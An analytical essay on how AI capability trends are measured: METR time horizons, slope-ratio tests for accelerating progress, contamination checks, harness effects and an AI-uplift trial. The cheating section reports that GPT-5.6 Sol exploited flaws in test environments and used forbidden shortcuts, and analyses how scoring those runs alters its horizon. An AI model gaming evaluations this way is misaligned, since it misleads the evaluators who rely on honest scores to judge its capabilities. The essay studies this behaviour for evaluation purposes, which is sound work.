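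Starting the fit later describes recent progress better but makes the growth rate more sensitive to measurement errors. The horizon doubled roughly 14 times from GPT-2 in 2019 to Opus 4.5, but only about 6.5 times from GPT-4 in 2023 to Opus 4.5. If the trend line were drawn through only the first and last systems, an error of a factor of two in the last horizon would throw the growth rate off by about 7% when starting from GPT-2 and 15% when starting from GPT-4.

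METR's sampling intervals show some of this uncertainty. The interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, and METR gives no interval for the figure since 2024. For the full period, METR gives an interval only for the old suite, 162 to 223 days. The two intervals do not overlap, which suggests that the difference between the long-run and recent rates isn't just sampling noise. This evidence is rough, because the intervals come from different suites and the recent systems appear in both trends.

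In METR's January 2026 note on the limits of its method, one of the original paper's main authors writes that the long-run slope, one doubling every six to seven months, matters more than any one model's exact horizon. He adds that it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. That sixfold difference changes the growth rate by about a fifth on a line through only GPT-2 and Opus 4.5, and would change it less on a line fitted to many systems.

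Errors in single horizons therefore have fairly little effect on the long-run slope, but that slope may still predict the next few years poorly. The same note reports that horizons rose about sixfold in the nine months after METR published its original paper, while the fitted seven-month doubling time would have given a rise of about 2.4-fold. This is a fair test because METR fitted the slope before it saw the new systems. Kwa and colleagues had noted in the paper that the trend might have sped up in 2024.

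Errors that grow with task length can distort a trend fitted to a recent period more than one fitted to a long period. METR has human timings for few of its longest tasks and estimates the rest, and only recent systems can solve many of these tasks. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that if the estimates are systematically wrong, METR could be misjudging how much growth sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler describes a related bias that can't be tested with METR's public data. If more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, the recorded lengths of those tasks are too short, and growth has been faster than METR estimates.

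Newer systems have changed the estimates little. In METR's results file for models up to April 2026, the doubling time is about 188 days over the whole period and 129 days since 2023, according to Dror Poleg's *The Task Horizon*. METR's next large update, in November, included the longer tasks described earlier. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says some capabilities are still growing exponentially, while models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment.

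That article also gives the doubling time on METR's original chart as four months. METR's 2025 paper gave about seven months. Four is close to the later figure for systems since 2023, and doubling times are easy to confuse when they are quoted without their start dates.

Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations of METR's chart have already failed. He reports that the length of real internal tasks that AI completed 80% of the time at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than those extrapolations predicted. Four months is a very short period for measuring a trend. OpenAI's daily work also differs from METR's test tasks, so Naam's comparison is better evidence against applying METR's trend to ordinary research work than against the trend on METR's own tasks.

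### Curves that agree about the past

Fitting a constant doubling time assumes that growth is exponential. METR compared linear, exponential and hyperbolic trends on AI models released from 2019 to March 2025. The horizon gains the same number of minutes each year in a linear trend, doubles at a steady pace in an exponential one, and becomes infinite at a finite date in a hyperbolic one. The exponential trend fitted much better than the other two.

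METR also rejects an S-shaped curve that levels off, because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. Such a curve looks exponential at first, so small differences in early data can produce very different estimates of where it will level off. This sensitivity is a good reason not to forecast a ceiling from these data, but it doesn't show that growth has no ceiling.

Moss reanalysed METR's results for systems from 2023 through GPT-5.2, fitting four curves for how ability changes over time. If ability follows a straight line, the horizon grows exponentially. A quadratic and a power law allow growth to speed up, while the fourth curve levels off. All four predicted the results almost equally well, each with an average squared error of 0.067. Moss concluded that the curves give very different forecasts despite fitting past results similarly, so a forecast depends heavily on which shape the forecaster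 considered plausible beforehand.

A METR employee replied that data from before 2023 would probably favour the straight line or a power law that bends only slightly. Moss then refitted the curves to all the data back to 2019 and found that, by his measure, they differed even less in predictive accuracy. He also saw a kink in the early data that no single smooth curve followed well. He did not test whether two lines joined at a bend would have done better.

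Such curves can stay close together for years. Suppose, for example, that the horizon is one hour today. On one path it doubles twice a year. On the other, the number of doublings after *t* years is 1.6*t* + 0.2*t*², so the doubling gradually speeds up.

| Years from now | Steady growth | Growth that speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 2 | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 4 | 256 hours | 776 hours |

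METR's intervals have usually extended about a factor of two in each direction, so an analyst with only the first two years of results could not tell these paths apart. Two years later, one horizon is three times the other.

The choice of model greatly affects long forecasts. METR's January note cites a model by AI Futures, a group that forecasts AI progress. One setting in that model controls how quickly successive doublings get easier, and METR reports that changing it can move the first "Automated Coder" AI from 2028 to 2050. Moss's dates vary less. For a horizon of 125 years at 80% success, an equal mix of his two accelerating curves gives a mean date of about April 2031, and the straight line gives one about 1.7 years later. The curve that levels off almost never reaches that horizon.

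The unit on the vertical axis also affects the shape of the trend. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for AI, so horizons measured in minutes could grow unusually fast across that range even if ability were rising steadily. An analyst who finds a bend in the trend should therefore check whether it also appears in ability estimates.

### Testing for a bend with a slope ratio

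Comparing start dates gives only a rough test for acceleration, because each longer period contains the shorter ones. A more direct test is to split the data at a chosen date, called a breakpoint, fit a line to each part, and divide the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 means the pace of progress did not change, and a ratio of 2 means it doubled.

Anthropic introduced this test in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It starts from the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI uses item response theory to combine many benchmarks into one score per model. Anthropic's version uses about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's internal ones. Few models and benchmarks link the two sources, so the scores aren't comparable with Epoch AI's.

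To fit the trend, Anthropic uses each model's best-scoring configuration and drops models that did not set a new record among Anthropic's models. It then repeats the test with the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The ratio ranges from 1.86 to 4.3.

With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4. The earlier slope is nearly the same in both fits, so the larger ratio in the second fit comes entirely from the later line, which covers only two models released two months apart.

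A single jump can produce this pattern. If scores normally grow by *s* points a year and the newest model lands *J* points above the old line, then on a line from the breakpoint to that model, *T* years later, the ratio is

1 + *J* / (*sT*)

With *s* = 15 and *J* = 6, the ratio is 3.4 for a breakpoint two months earlier, 1.8 for six months and 1.4 for a year. The jump is the same each time, but it looks like faster growth when it is spread over a shorter period. As later models extend the line, the ratio falls toward 1 if developers return to the old pace and stays high if the new pace lasts.

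In April, Anthropic could not yet distinguish these cases and wrote that it didn't know whether the change would continue. It had removed groups of benchmarks and models to check that the ratio was fairly stable. It had also refitted the index at each earlier release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. It was most uncertain about the choice of benchmarks. Most were too easy for Mythos Preview, so the model's score had wide error bars, and a different reasonable selection could have raised or lowered it.

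The next card, for Claude Opus 4.7, came out nine days later and gave some reason to suspect a jump. Anthropic fitted a line to its record-setting models through Opus 4.6 and got a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, while Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 above it, within the error bars. With 5.8 and 13.6, the formula gives ratios of about 2.2 and 3.6 for breakpoints at Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. These roughly match the published 1.86 and 4.3, so one unusually capable model could account for most of what Anthropic saw.

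Opus 4.7 had no effect on the slope ratio, because Mythos Preview already held the record. A line through all of Anthropic's models would have included Opus 4.7 and shown less acceleration. But Opus 4.7 came out too soon after Mythos Preview to show what Mythos Preview would contribute to later research.

Later estimates of the speed-up were below 4.3 but well above 1. According to thezvi, the speed-up was at least 1.5 times in the Opus 5.5 card and about 1.7 times in the Haiku 5.5 card. METR's November study raised the second figure to 1.9 by adding unreleased models.

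The formula gives a rough check of whether the Mythos jump alone could explain METR's figure. A year after the breakpoint, a jump of 5.8 points on a slope of 13.6 points a year would give a ratio of about 1.4. A line fitted to evenly spaced models, with the jump halfway through the year, would give about 1.6. METR's central estimate is higher than both, but its interval starts at 1.5, below the second ratio. The evidence therefore favours continued faster growth over a single jump, but it depends heavily on the unreleased models. The check also assumes that the index stayed much the same between April and November.

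The choice of baseline period also matters, because slow growth in that period raises the ratio of recent to earlier growth. METR used March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low. If normal growth were 20% higher than in METR's baseline, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. METR's overall judgment is that growth sped up by a factor of 1.3 to 3, a range that allows for more than the sampling error in the index.

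### Comparing accelerations from different sources

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI fitted a two-part line to the best score from any developer's model on its own index. It found that the best score grew by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before.

This finding resembles METR's 1.9 for Anthropic but concerns a different period. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so Epoch AI's fast period covers nearly all of METR's slow one. If both findings are correct, growth may have sped up twice, and a fit with a single breakpoint would not separate the two changes. The comparison is loose because Epoch AI's index covers the whole field, while METR used Anthropic's version of it for one company.

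The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) revised its estimate of the doubling time for cybersecurity time horizons from 8 months to 4.7 months, which raises the implied yearly growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. AISI was revising its estimate of one trend, not comparing an early period with a late one, so the change could mean that progress sped up or that the first estimate was too low. An analyst could tell these apart by fitting both periods with the same tasks and budget.

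AISI's revision made its trend about 70% steeper, while raising the token limit made its trend for the past year's models about 60% steeper. If two estimates use different token limits, the effect of that difference could therefore be mistaken for an acceleration almost as large as the one AISI's revision implies.

### Faster progress, its cause and the safety threshold

A slope ratio of 2 or more does not by itself show that Anthropic has reached its threshold of two years' progress in one. That conclusion requires showing separately that progress became faster, that AI caused the increase, and that the part caused by AI was large enough.

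Moving the breakpoint directly affects only the claim about speed. All of Anthropic's ratios in April were above 1, so the direction held, but their size varied with the breakpoint. One was 1.86, below the threshold of 2, and another was 4.3, far above it. Anyone using the ratio to test the threshold could have reversed the result by choosing another breakpoint.

A breakpoint can't show what caused a trend to change. Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that the bend in April did not come from AI doubling the company's pace. One was that it had interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify and found that they had worked without significant help from AI. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence but the hardest to substantiate publicly, because the research is confidential. It shared more detail with external reviewers.

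Anthropic also pointed out that the slope reflects past contributions. If AI helped build Mythos Preview, it was earlier models that helped, and Mythos Preview's own contribution would appear only in its successors. This is a fair reason not to credit Mythos Preview with the bend. It also means that a slope ratio will detect a dangerous model only after its developer has used it to build others.

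The third reason concerned productivity. Technical staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they were without AI. Anthropic estimated that this would less than double the pace of overall progress, partly because testing ideas also takes computing power. It estimated that doubling the pace would require a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.

That estimate depends on how strongly progress responds to researchers' output, and it can be roughly reconstructed from Anthropic's figures. Suppose the speedup in progress equals the productivity gain raised to a fixed power. If a 40-fold gain is needed to double the rate of progress, the power is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by a factor of 1.3. With a power of 0.4, the same gain speeds it up by a factor of 1.7. By October, staff were reporting a 12-fold gain from the best internal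 model, which would speed up progress by a factor of 1.6 with the lower power and 2.7 with the higher one. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, because staff answered them quickly and individual gains don't add up to an equal gain for the company.

The last reason was that Anthropic had investigated several early claims of major research contributions by Mythos Preview and found the contributions smaller than claimed. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledged that following up only positive claims introduces some selection bias.

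Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. Its main reason was that, in daily use, the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers, especially senior ones. One of 18 staff surveyed thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. The conclusion therefore didn't depend on the slope ratio, and no choice of breakpoint would have reversed it.

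By November, the evidence on what caused the speed-up had changed, and METR was confident that it wasn't faster growth in computing power. 80,000 Hours reports that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up but could not explain why it lasted.

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for 80% of the increase in speed from 1 to 1.9. If contributions to the speed-up add, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. For AI alone to double the pace with the same 80% share, the total speed-up would have to be 2.25. That is above METR's central estimate and inside its interval, so AI may have crossed the doubling threshold, but the estimate doesn't establish that it has. Cotra's view that Anthropic has probably crossed it requires a larger speed-up, a larger share for AI, or a reading of the threshold that counts the whole increase.

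## Varying the tasks, the runs counted and the test set-up

Analysts who agree on difficulty, budget and dates can still reach different results, because results also depend on the choice of tasks, whether the answers were public, how to score disallowed shortcuts, and which software surrounds the model. An analyst can test each factor by changing it alone and recalculating. In METR's data, some of these changes barely affect a model's time horizon, but one makes it more than 20 times as long.

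### Few tasks at the lengths that matter

A suite can contain hundreds of tasks and still have only a few that affect the newest system's horizon, because that system solves nearly all the short ones. The December 2025 post that claimed METR's curve produces its own trend, narrated on the podcast *LessWrong (Curated & Popular)*, also made this complaint. During 2025 the leading systems' horizons moved through the one-to-four-hour range, where METR's original suite had just 14 tasks.

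With 14 tasks, each task accounts for about 7 percentage points of a system's success rate. If a system solves half of them, the typical sampling error is about 13 points, so two lucky successes could raise its rate to 64%. METR's horizons are steadier because the fitted curve also uses results from tasks of other lengths, but this depends on the curve having the right shape.

In METR's January 2026 note on the limits of its method, Thomas Kwa also wrote that METR had put the quality of tasks ahead of their quantity. The number was fine at first, he said, but the lack of tasks longer than two hours was becoming a problem. He defended the long-run growth rate, which is based on task lengths that differ by a factor of about 10,000, and said it made little sense to care whether a model was 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. Kwa and the critic can both be right, because fourteen tasks are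 too few to separate two strong systems, but the trend from seconds to hours doesn't depend on them.

A week later METR enlarged the suite, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising the description or human time of another 53. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But the suite soon ran short of longer tasks. In a February progress report, METR (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, and The Decoder points out that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more.

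Most of the new horizons fell inside the old confidence intervals, but this is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because those intervals account for the variation expected from an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share 155 tasks, some of them revised. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. If so, the two suites estimate slightly different quantities, and the faster growth since 2023 on the new suite doesn't show that the old estimate was wrong.

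### Leaving tasks out and changing their weights

An analyst can use a leave-one-out check to find out whether a few tasks are responsible for a result. The analyst recalculates the result once for each task, leaving out only that task. The report should give the largest change and the task that caused it. If removing one task reverses the conclusion, the conclusion depends on that task. Such dependence can also widen a confidence interval, but the interval doesn't identify the task.

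Leave-one-family-out checks remove similar tasks together. If a suite has 20 versions of one problem, deleting a single version changes little because the other 19 remain. Barry used the same deletions to compare how well different curves predict missing results, whereas here the analyst measures how far the horizon moves. The groups can also be whole benchmarks. Zhu, for example, removed six suspect benchmarks from his price index.

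Changing the weights is a less drastic version of the same test. Suppose a system solves 20 versions of one problem 90% of the time and five unrelated tasks of the same length 30% of the time. In the table, *n* is the number of tasks in a family.

| Weight of each task | Share of weight on the 20 versions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 80% | 78% |
| 1/√*n* (METR's choice) | 47% | 58% |
| 1/*n* (every family counts equally) | 17% | 40% |

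If every task has equal weight, the system succeeds on well over half of the tasks at this length, so its 50% horizon should be longer than this, but it should be shorter if every task family has equal weight. The right weighting depends on how often the real work repeats the same problem.

METR's time horizons changed by less than 10% when Barry weighted all tasks equally, which suggests that large and small task families give similar results for tasks of similar length. The change could be larger in a suite with one very large family, so the check is worth repeating for each suite.

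### Public and private tasks

When tasks and solutions are public, they can end up in a model's training data, and the model may recall an answer instead of working it out. Evaluators can check for this by recalculating the result using only private tasks. A drop suggests recall if it is much larger than the drop from removing the same number of private tasks of similar length. The evidence is stronger if the drop affects only models trained after the tasks became public.

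34 tasks in METR's suite have public descriptions and solutions: one of the 66 shortest tasks, 28 of the 157 from HCAST (which supplies most of the longer tasks), and all five from RE-Bench. The public versions come with a request not to train on them.

In work METR reported in March 2026, Barry removed all 34 and refitted the curves. Most 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, some up and some down. The 80% horizons changed more, and many recent models did somewhat worse. The exception at 50% was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

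A few RE-Bench tasks account for almost all of that fall. Claude Opus 4.5 had already solved 28 of the 34 public tasks on every run, so Opus 4.6 could improve on only six. Four of those six were from RE-Bench, and their success rates rose from 0% to 100%, 25% to 100%, 25% to 86% and 50% to 100%. The other two were from HCAST, and Opus 4.6 improved on one of them. Because RE-Bench tasks count as eight hours long, these successes raise the curve near the point where it crosses 50%. The five RE-Bench tasks make up about a sixth of the suite's tasks of eight hours or more.

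Memorization is one possible explanation. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorized the RE-Bench material. Scores on the public tasks can't show whether memorization is the explanation, because Opus 4.5 already did so well on those outside RE-Bench that there was little room for improvement.

Opus 4.6 may simply be good at this sort of work. RE-Bench problems involve optimizing something, and Opus 4.6 also did particularly well on other optimization tasks in Anthropic's tests. Barry suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect a horizon. Both explanations could be right, since the skill can be real while the suite gives it too much or too little weight. The 12-hour figure is more relevant if about a sixth of the day-long work an analyst cares about resembles RE-Bench, and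 the 7-hour figure is more relevant if hardly any of it does. New private tasks of the same type would help separate skill from memory, because a model that had only memorized the public ones should do worse on them.

With the shared-slope logistic, the figures in Barry's note still imply a drop from about 8.4 hours to 5.8, or 31%, so the fall doesn't come from METR's choice of curve. Leaving out one family at a time might well not have revealed it, because each of the five RE-Bench tasks has its own family name and would have been removed separately. Anyone whose suite combines several collections should therefore also leave out each collection as a whole.

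Both horizons for Opus 4.6 lie within METR's wide confidence interval, but only the one measured on all tasks supports the claim that the horizon more than doubled from Opus 4.5. On all tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon was between 2.2 and 2.8 times as long as Opus 4.5's, allowing for METR's March correction. On private tasks, it was between 1.2 and 1.9 times as long, if Opus 4.5's horizon changed by no more than 10%.

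Private tasks prevent a model from recalling answers, but developers can still train it on similar problems. Kwa notes that developers can turn anything a program can grade into a training exercise, and that they train heavily on these. The December post claimed that a developer could lengthen its models' horizons by training them on cybersecurity contests. A horizon that does not shrink on private tasks may therefore still overstate how well the model does at work that is harder to grade.

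### Scoring runs in which the system cheated

METR counts a run as cheating when the system exploits a flaw in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. METR says that language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, people look for more by hand, and several reviewers then decide whether to change the score.

These decisions largely determined the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had detected cheating more often by this model than by any other public model it had tested using the same software. METR calculated the model's horizon under three scoring rules.

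| Cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval | What the rule measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | How often the system solves tasks by permitted means |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | How often it succeeds when it doesn't cheat |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | How often it gets a passing score by any means |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which suits a user who wants to know how often the system will do the job as asked. None of the rules directly measures how capable Sol would be if it couldn't cheat. The first rule treats Sol as unable to solve any task on which it cheated, and the last treats it as able to solve all of them.

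Leaving out the runs in which a system cheated, instead of counting them as failures or successes, changes the mix of tasks being tested. Suppose a system makes six attempts at each of two eight-hour tasks. On the first task it never cheats, and it succeeds five times and fails once. On the second it cheats every time. Its success rate is 5 of 12 (42%) if cheating counts as failure and 11 of 12 (92%) if it counts as success. If the analyst discards the cheating runs, the rate is 5 of 6 (83%), but that figure describes only the first task, since the second has no runs left. If a system cheats mainly when it is stuck, discarding those runs would remove the tasks it finds hardest and overstate its capability.

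Similarly, after METR discarded the runs in which Sol cheated, it had no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most useful for estimating Sol's horizon. The upper limit of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

In the example, the failure and success rules give the lowest and highest rates the system could have achieved without cheating, provided blocking the shortcuts would not have changed its other runs. The two rules don't bound a fitted horizon as strictly. Failures on easy tasks lengthened the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6. If Sol cheated on some short tasks, marking those runs as failures could have lengthened its 50% horizon too, so 11.3 hours isn't a guaranteed minimum. Any cheating METR missed counts as success under all three rules.

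The rule for counting runs with cheating can reverse a ranking. METR had estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more. The Decoder notes that Sol's estimate is below that if cheating counts as failure and far above it if cheating counts as success. Even under the standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, we can't conclude that Sol is behind, because the interval for its estimate extends to 40 hours.

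When the rules lead to different conclusions, the best remedy is to fix the tasks and rerun them. METR had already removed or rewritten some easily exploited tasks when it enlarged the suite in January. Rewording the instructions is another useful variation, since METR believes prompts and task descriptions affect how often a model cheats.

METR did not consider any of the three horizons a robust measure of Sol's capabilities. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared with it, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that Sol was not far beyond the best existing systems at software and research work.

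No choice of scoring rule would therefore have changed the verdict, which depends on the developer's own scores and on the assumption that Sol did not depart sharply from the trend. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's report. METR says it didn't change any conclusions in response, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### The software around the model

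A scaffold, or harness, is the software that gives a model tools, carries out its commands and controls how much of its earlier work it can access. An analyst can test the harness's influence by running the same model on the same tasks with a different harness. The harness matters most for comparisons between models when it helps some more than others.

METR compared two test set-ups when it moved from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. It ran five models on the original 170 tasks with both. With the move to Inspect, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78. Sonnet's horizon therefore went from 1.3 to 2.1 times o3's, although the tasks and models were the same. Comparing success rates task by task, METR found that GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with Vivaria. On the enlarged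 suite, however, o3's horizons were nearly identical, at 116 minutes with Vivaria and 119 with Inspect, so chance may explain part of its gap on the original tasks.

METR's general-purpose scaffolds might also hold models back. METR (2026) published a test by Nikola Jurkovic of Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models. When he resampled the results many times, Claude Code with Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon than METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex with GPT-5 did in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

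Jurkovic quadrupled Claude Code's budget to 32 million tokens in case it needed more, but the horizon barely changed. He also warned that his versions of the two products were still rough, and that a GPT-5 variant trained for Codex might do better with it. His results make a large effect unlikely for these two models, but they can't rule out a moderate one.

The harness made a far larger difference on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published the day the model launched in September 2026, gave two headline scores for it on the same set of games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

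The lower score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which gives every developer's models the same minimal interface and lets the model choose which notes to keep. The higher one comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize treats only the Standard harness scores as comparable across developers. The adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it.

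The headline scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of the harness alone. ARC Prize tested six levels with each harness, and four of those levels are shown here.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

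The adapter adds 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. The 99.9% is the best of six adapter results, but the worst is 96.7%, so choosing a different one would change little. With the Standard harness, effort level makes a large difference.

OpenAI had argued for the adapter's features before Astra's launch. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history became too long, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. METR may have seen so little difference between scaffolds because they all let the model keep enough of its earlier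 work.

OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings its own products use. That suits someone deciding whether to use Astra, but it makes developers' models harder to compare because each runs with different software. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Claude Opus 5, which had previously scored 30.2%, cleared every level with a harness Nvidia built. The score also depends on the number of actions, so a model can clear every level and still score below 100%. Astra leads Opus 5 by 32 points on the Standard harness, but much of that lead might disappear if both models had software made for them.

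Several news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. TNW acknowledges making this mistake. When both models use the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, a difference of 55 points instead of 92. This is still a large improvement over Sol. The claim that Astra plays as efficiently as people is less certain, because ARC Prize supports it with a result from the adapter, where Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

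## Adjusting studies that compare people with and without AI

Benchmarks measure what an AI system can do, while uplift studies measure how much it helps people by comparing their results, or the time they need, with and without it. Task difficulty can distort this comparison too, because people may use AI only for certain kinds of work. Researchers can prevent this by randomly assigning when people can use AI.

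### What random assignment removes and what it leaves

If developers choose to use AI for routine tasks and do the difficult ones by hand, the tasks done with AI will take less time even if AI doesn't help. Random assignment prevents this bias because a task's difficulty can't affect whether it is assigned to AI. The two groups of tasks will still differ by chance, including in ways nobody thought to measure, but these differences shrink as the number of tasks grows, and the confidence interval allows for them.

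Random assignment makes the comparison fair only for tasks that enter the study. If developers hold back some tasks, the result is still fair for the tasks they submit, but it may not describe their work as a whole. If they abandon tasks after learning that they can't use AI, the comparison becomes unfair, because the remaining tasks without AI may be the easy ones. Random assignment also can't correct mistakes in how developers record their time.

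### METR's early-2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial of this kind. The 16 developers recruited worked on large, mature software projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks from their project and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and reported their own working times. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

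Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. The 19% is the effect of allowing AI, since developers could choose not to use it. In the screen recordings METR labelled, they didn't prompt an AI model on about one in six of the tasks where AI was allowed.

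The headline estimate adjusts for forecast time with the regression

ln *T* = *α* + *β* × AI + *δ* × ln *F* + error

Here *T* is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI tools and 0 otherwise, and *F* is the forecast time without AI. The percentage change in time is exp(*β*) − 1, so a 19% slowdown corresponds to a *β* of about 0.17.

Without the adjustment, the average time was 34% longer with AI. By chance, the tasks with AI allowed were slightly harder, with forecasts averaging 116 minutes compared with 106 for the others. If actual times rise in proportion to forecasts, this difference alone would make the average about 9% longer. Dividing 1.34 by 116/106 to remove this difference reduces the slowdown to about 22%.

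The remaining gap may come from the logarithms, which give less weight to a few very long tasks. Suppose two tasks take an hour each without AI, but half an hour and two hours with it. On a logarithmic scale these changes cancel out, so the regression shows no change, even though the total time has risen from 2 hours to 2.5. The two methods give the same result only if AI doesn't change the spread of times around their forecasts. Total time would matter more to someone who pays developers by the hour.

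### Adjusting for what developers report before and after assignment

Adjusting for the forecasts is safe because the developers made them before the coin flip, so AI could not have affected them. Tasks with equal forecasts can therefore be compared fairly. Inaccurate forecasts remove less of the noise, but they don't favour either condition.

In this trial, the forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with actual times. They therefore account for about 36% of the variation, and adjusting for them makes the confidence interval about 20% narrower. Without the forecasts, METR would have needed over 50% more tasks to get the same precision. These estimates are approximate because the correlation is for times in minutes, while the regression uses their logarithms.

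Developers could also rate each task's difficulty after finishing it, when they know much more about it. But by then AI may have affected the rating. In the invented example below, each condition has equal numbers of three kinds of task, and AI speeds up only the medium ones. Developers later call a task easy if it took less than 90 minutes and hard if it took longer.

| Kind of task | Time and rating without AI | Time and rating with AI |
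|---|---|---|
| Short | 60 minutes, easy | 60 minutes, easy |
| Medium | 120 minutes, hard | 80 minutes, easy |
| Long | 240 minutes, hard | 240 minutes, hard |

AI lowers the average time by roughly 10%, from 140 minutes to about 127. An analyst who adjusts for the difficulty ratings compares times separately for tasks rated "easy" and tasks rated "hard". With AI, the average rises from 60 minutes to 70 among "easy" tasks and from 180 to 240 among "hard" tasks. The adjusted result shows a slowdown in both groups, even though AI slowed down no task, because AI moved the medium tasks from the "hard" group to the "easy" group.

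Adjusting for reported effort causes the same problem if AI makes work feel easier, as some of METR's developers said it did. So does adjusting for the amount of code written. In the early-2025 trial, developers wrote 47% more lines per forecast hour when they could use AI, although this difference was not statistically significant. A comparison of time per line would therefore show a saving of about 19% (1.19/1.47 = 0.81) instead of the 19% slowdown. That would be right only if the extra lines were useful work, and Becker and colleagues point out that AI can produce longer code that does the same thing. They avoided the problem by defining the tasks before assignment and measuring the time to finish them.

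### How the slowdown held up

The table shows how the estimate changed when METR altered the analysis or restricted the data.

| Change | Estimated slowdown |
|---|---|
| None (headline specification) | 19% |
| No adjustment for forecasts | 34% |
| Extreme assumptions about missing time after code review | 14% or 23% |
| Leave out 25 tasks that METR randomized differently | 20% |
| Only developers with similar editors in both conditions | 24% |
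| Only developers who left no assigned task unfinished | 21% |
| Only developers who finished all their tasks without AI | 42% |

The missing times are for 27 tasks that no one had reviewed by the end of the study. METR assumed an extra hour of later work in one condition and none in the other, then did the reverse. It also compared the times developers reported with the lengths of their screen recordings. On the same subset of tasks, the slowdown was 24% using reported times and 25% using recording lengths.

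The direction is therefore stable, but the slowdown's statistical significance is less certain. The headline interval starts at only 2%. When METR resampled developers first and then tasks within developers, the interval became somewhat wider and may include zero. All the specifications use data from the same 16 developers, so they can't show how AI would have affected others. Becker and colleagues note that AI might well speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

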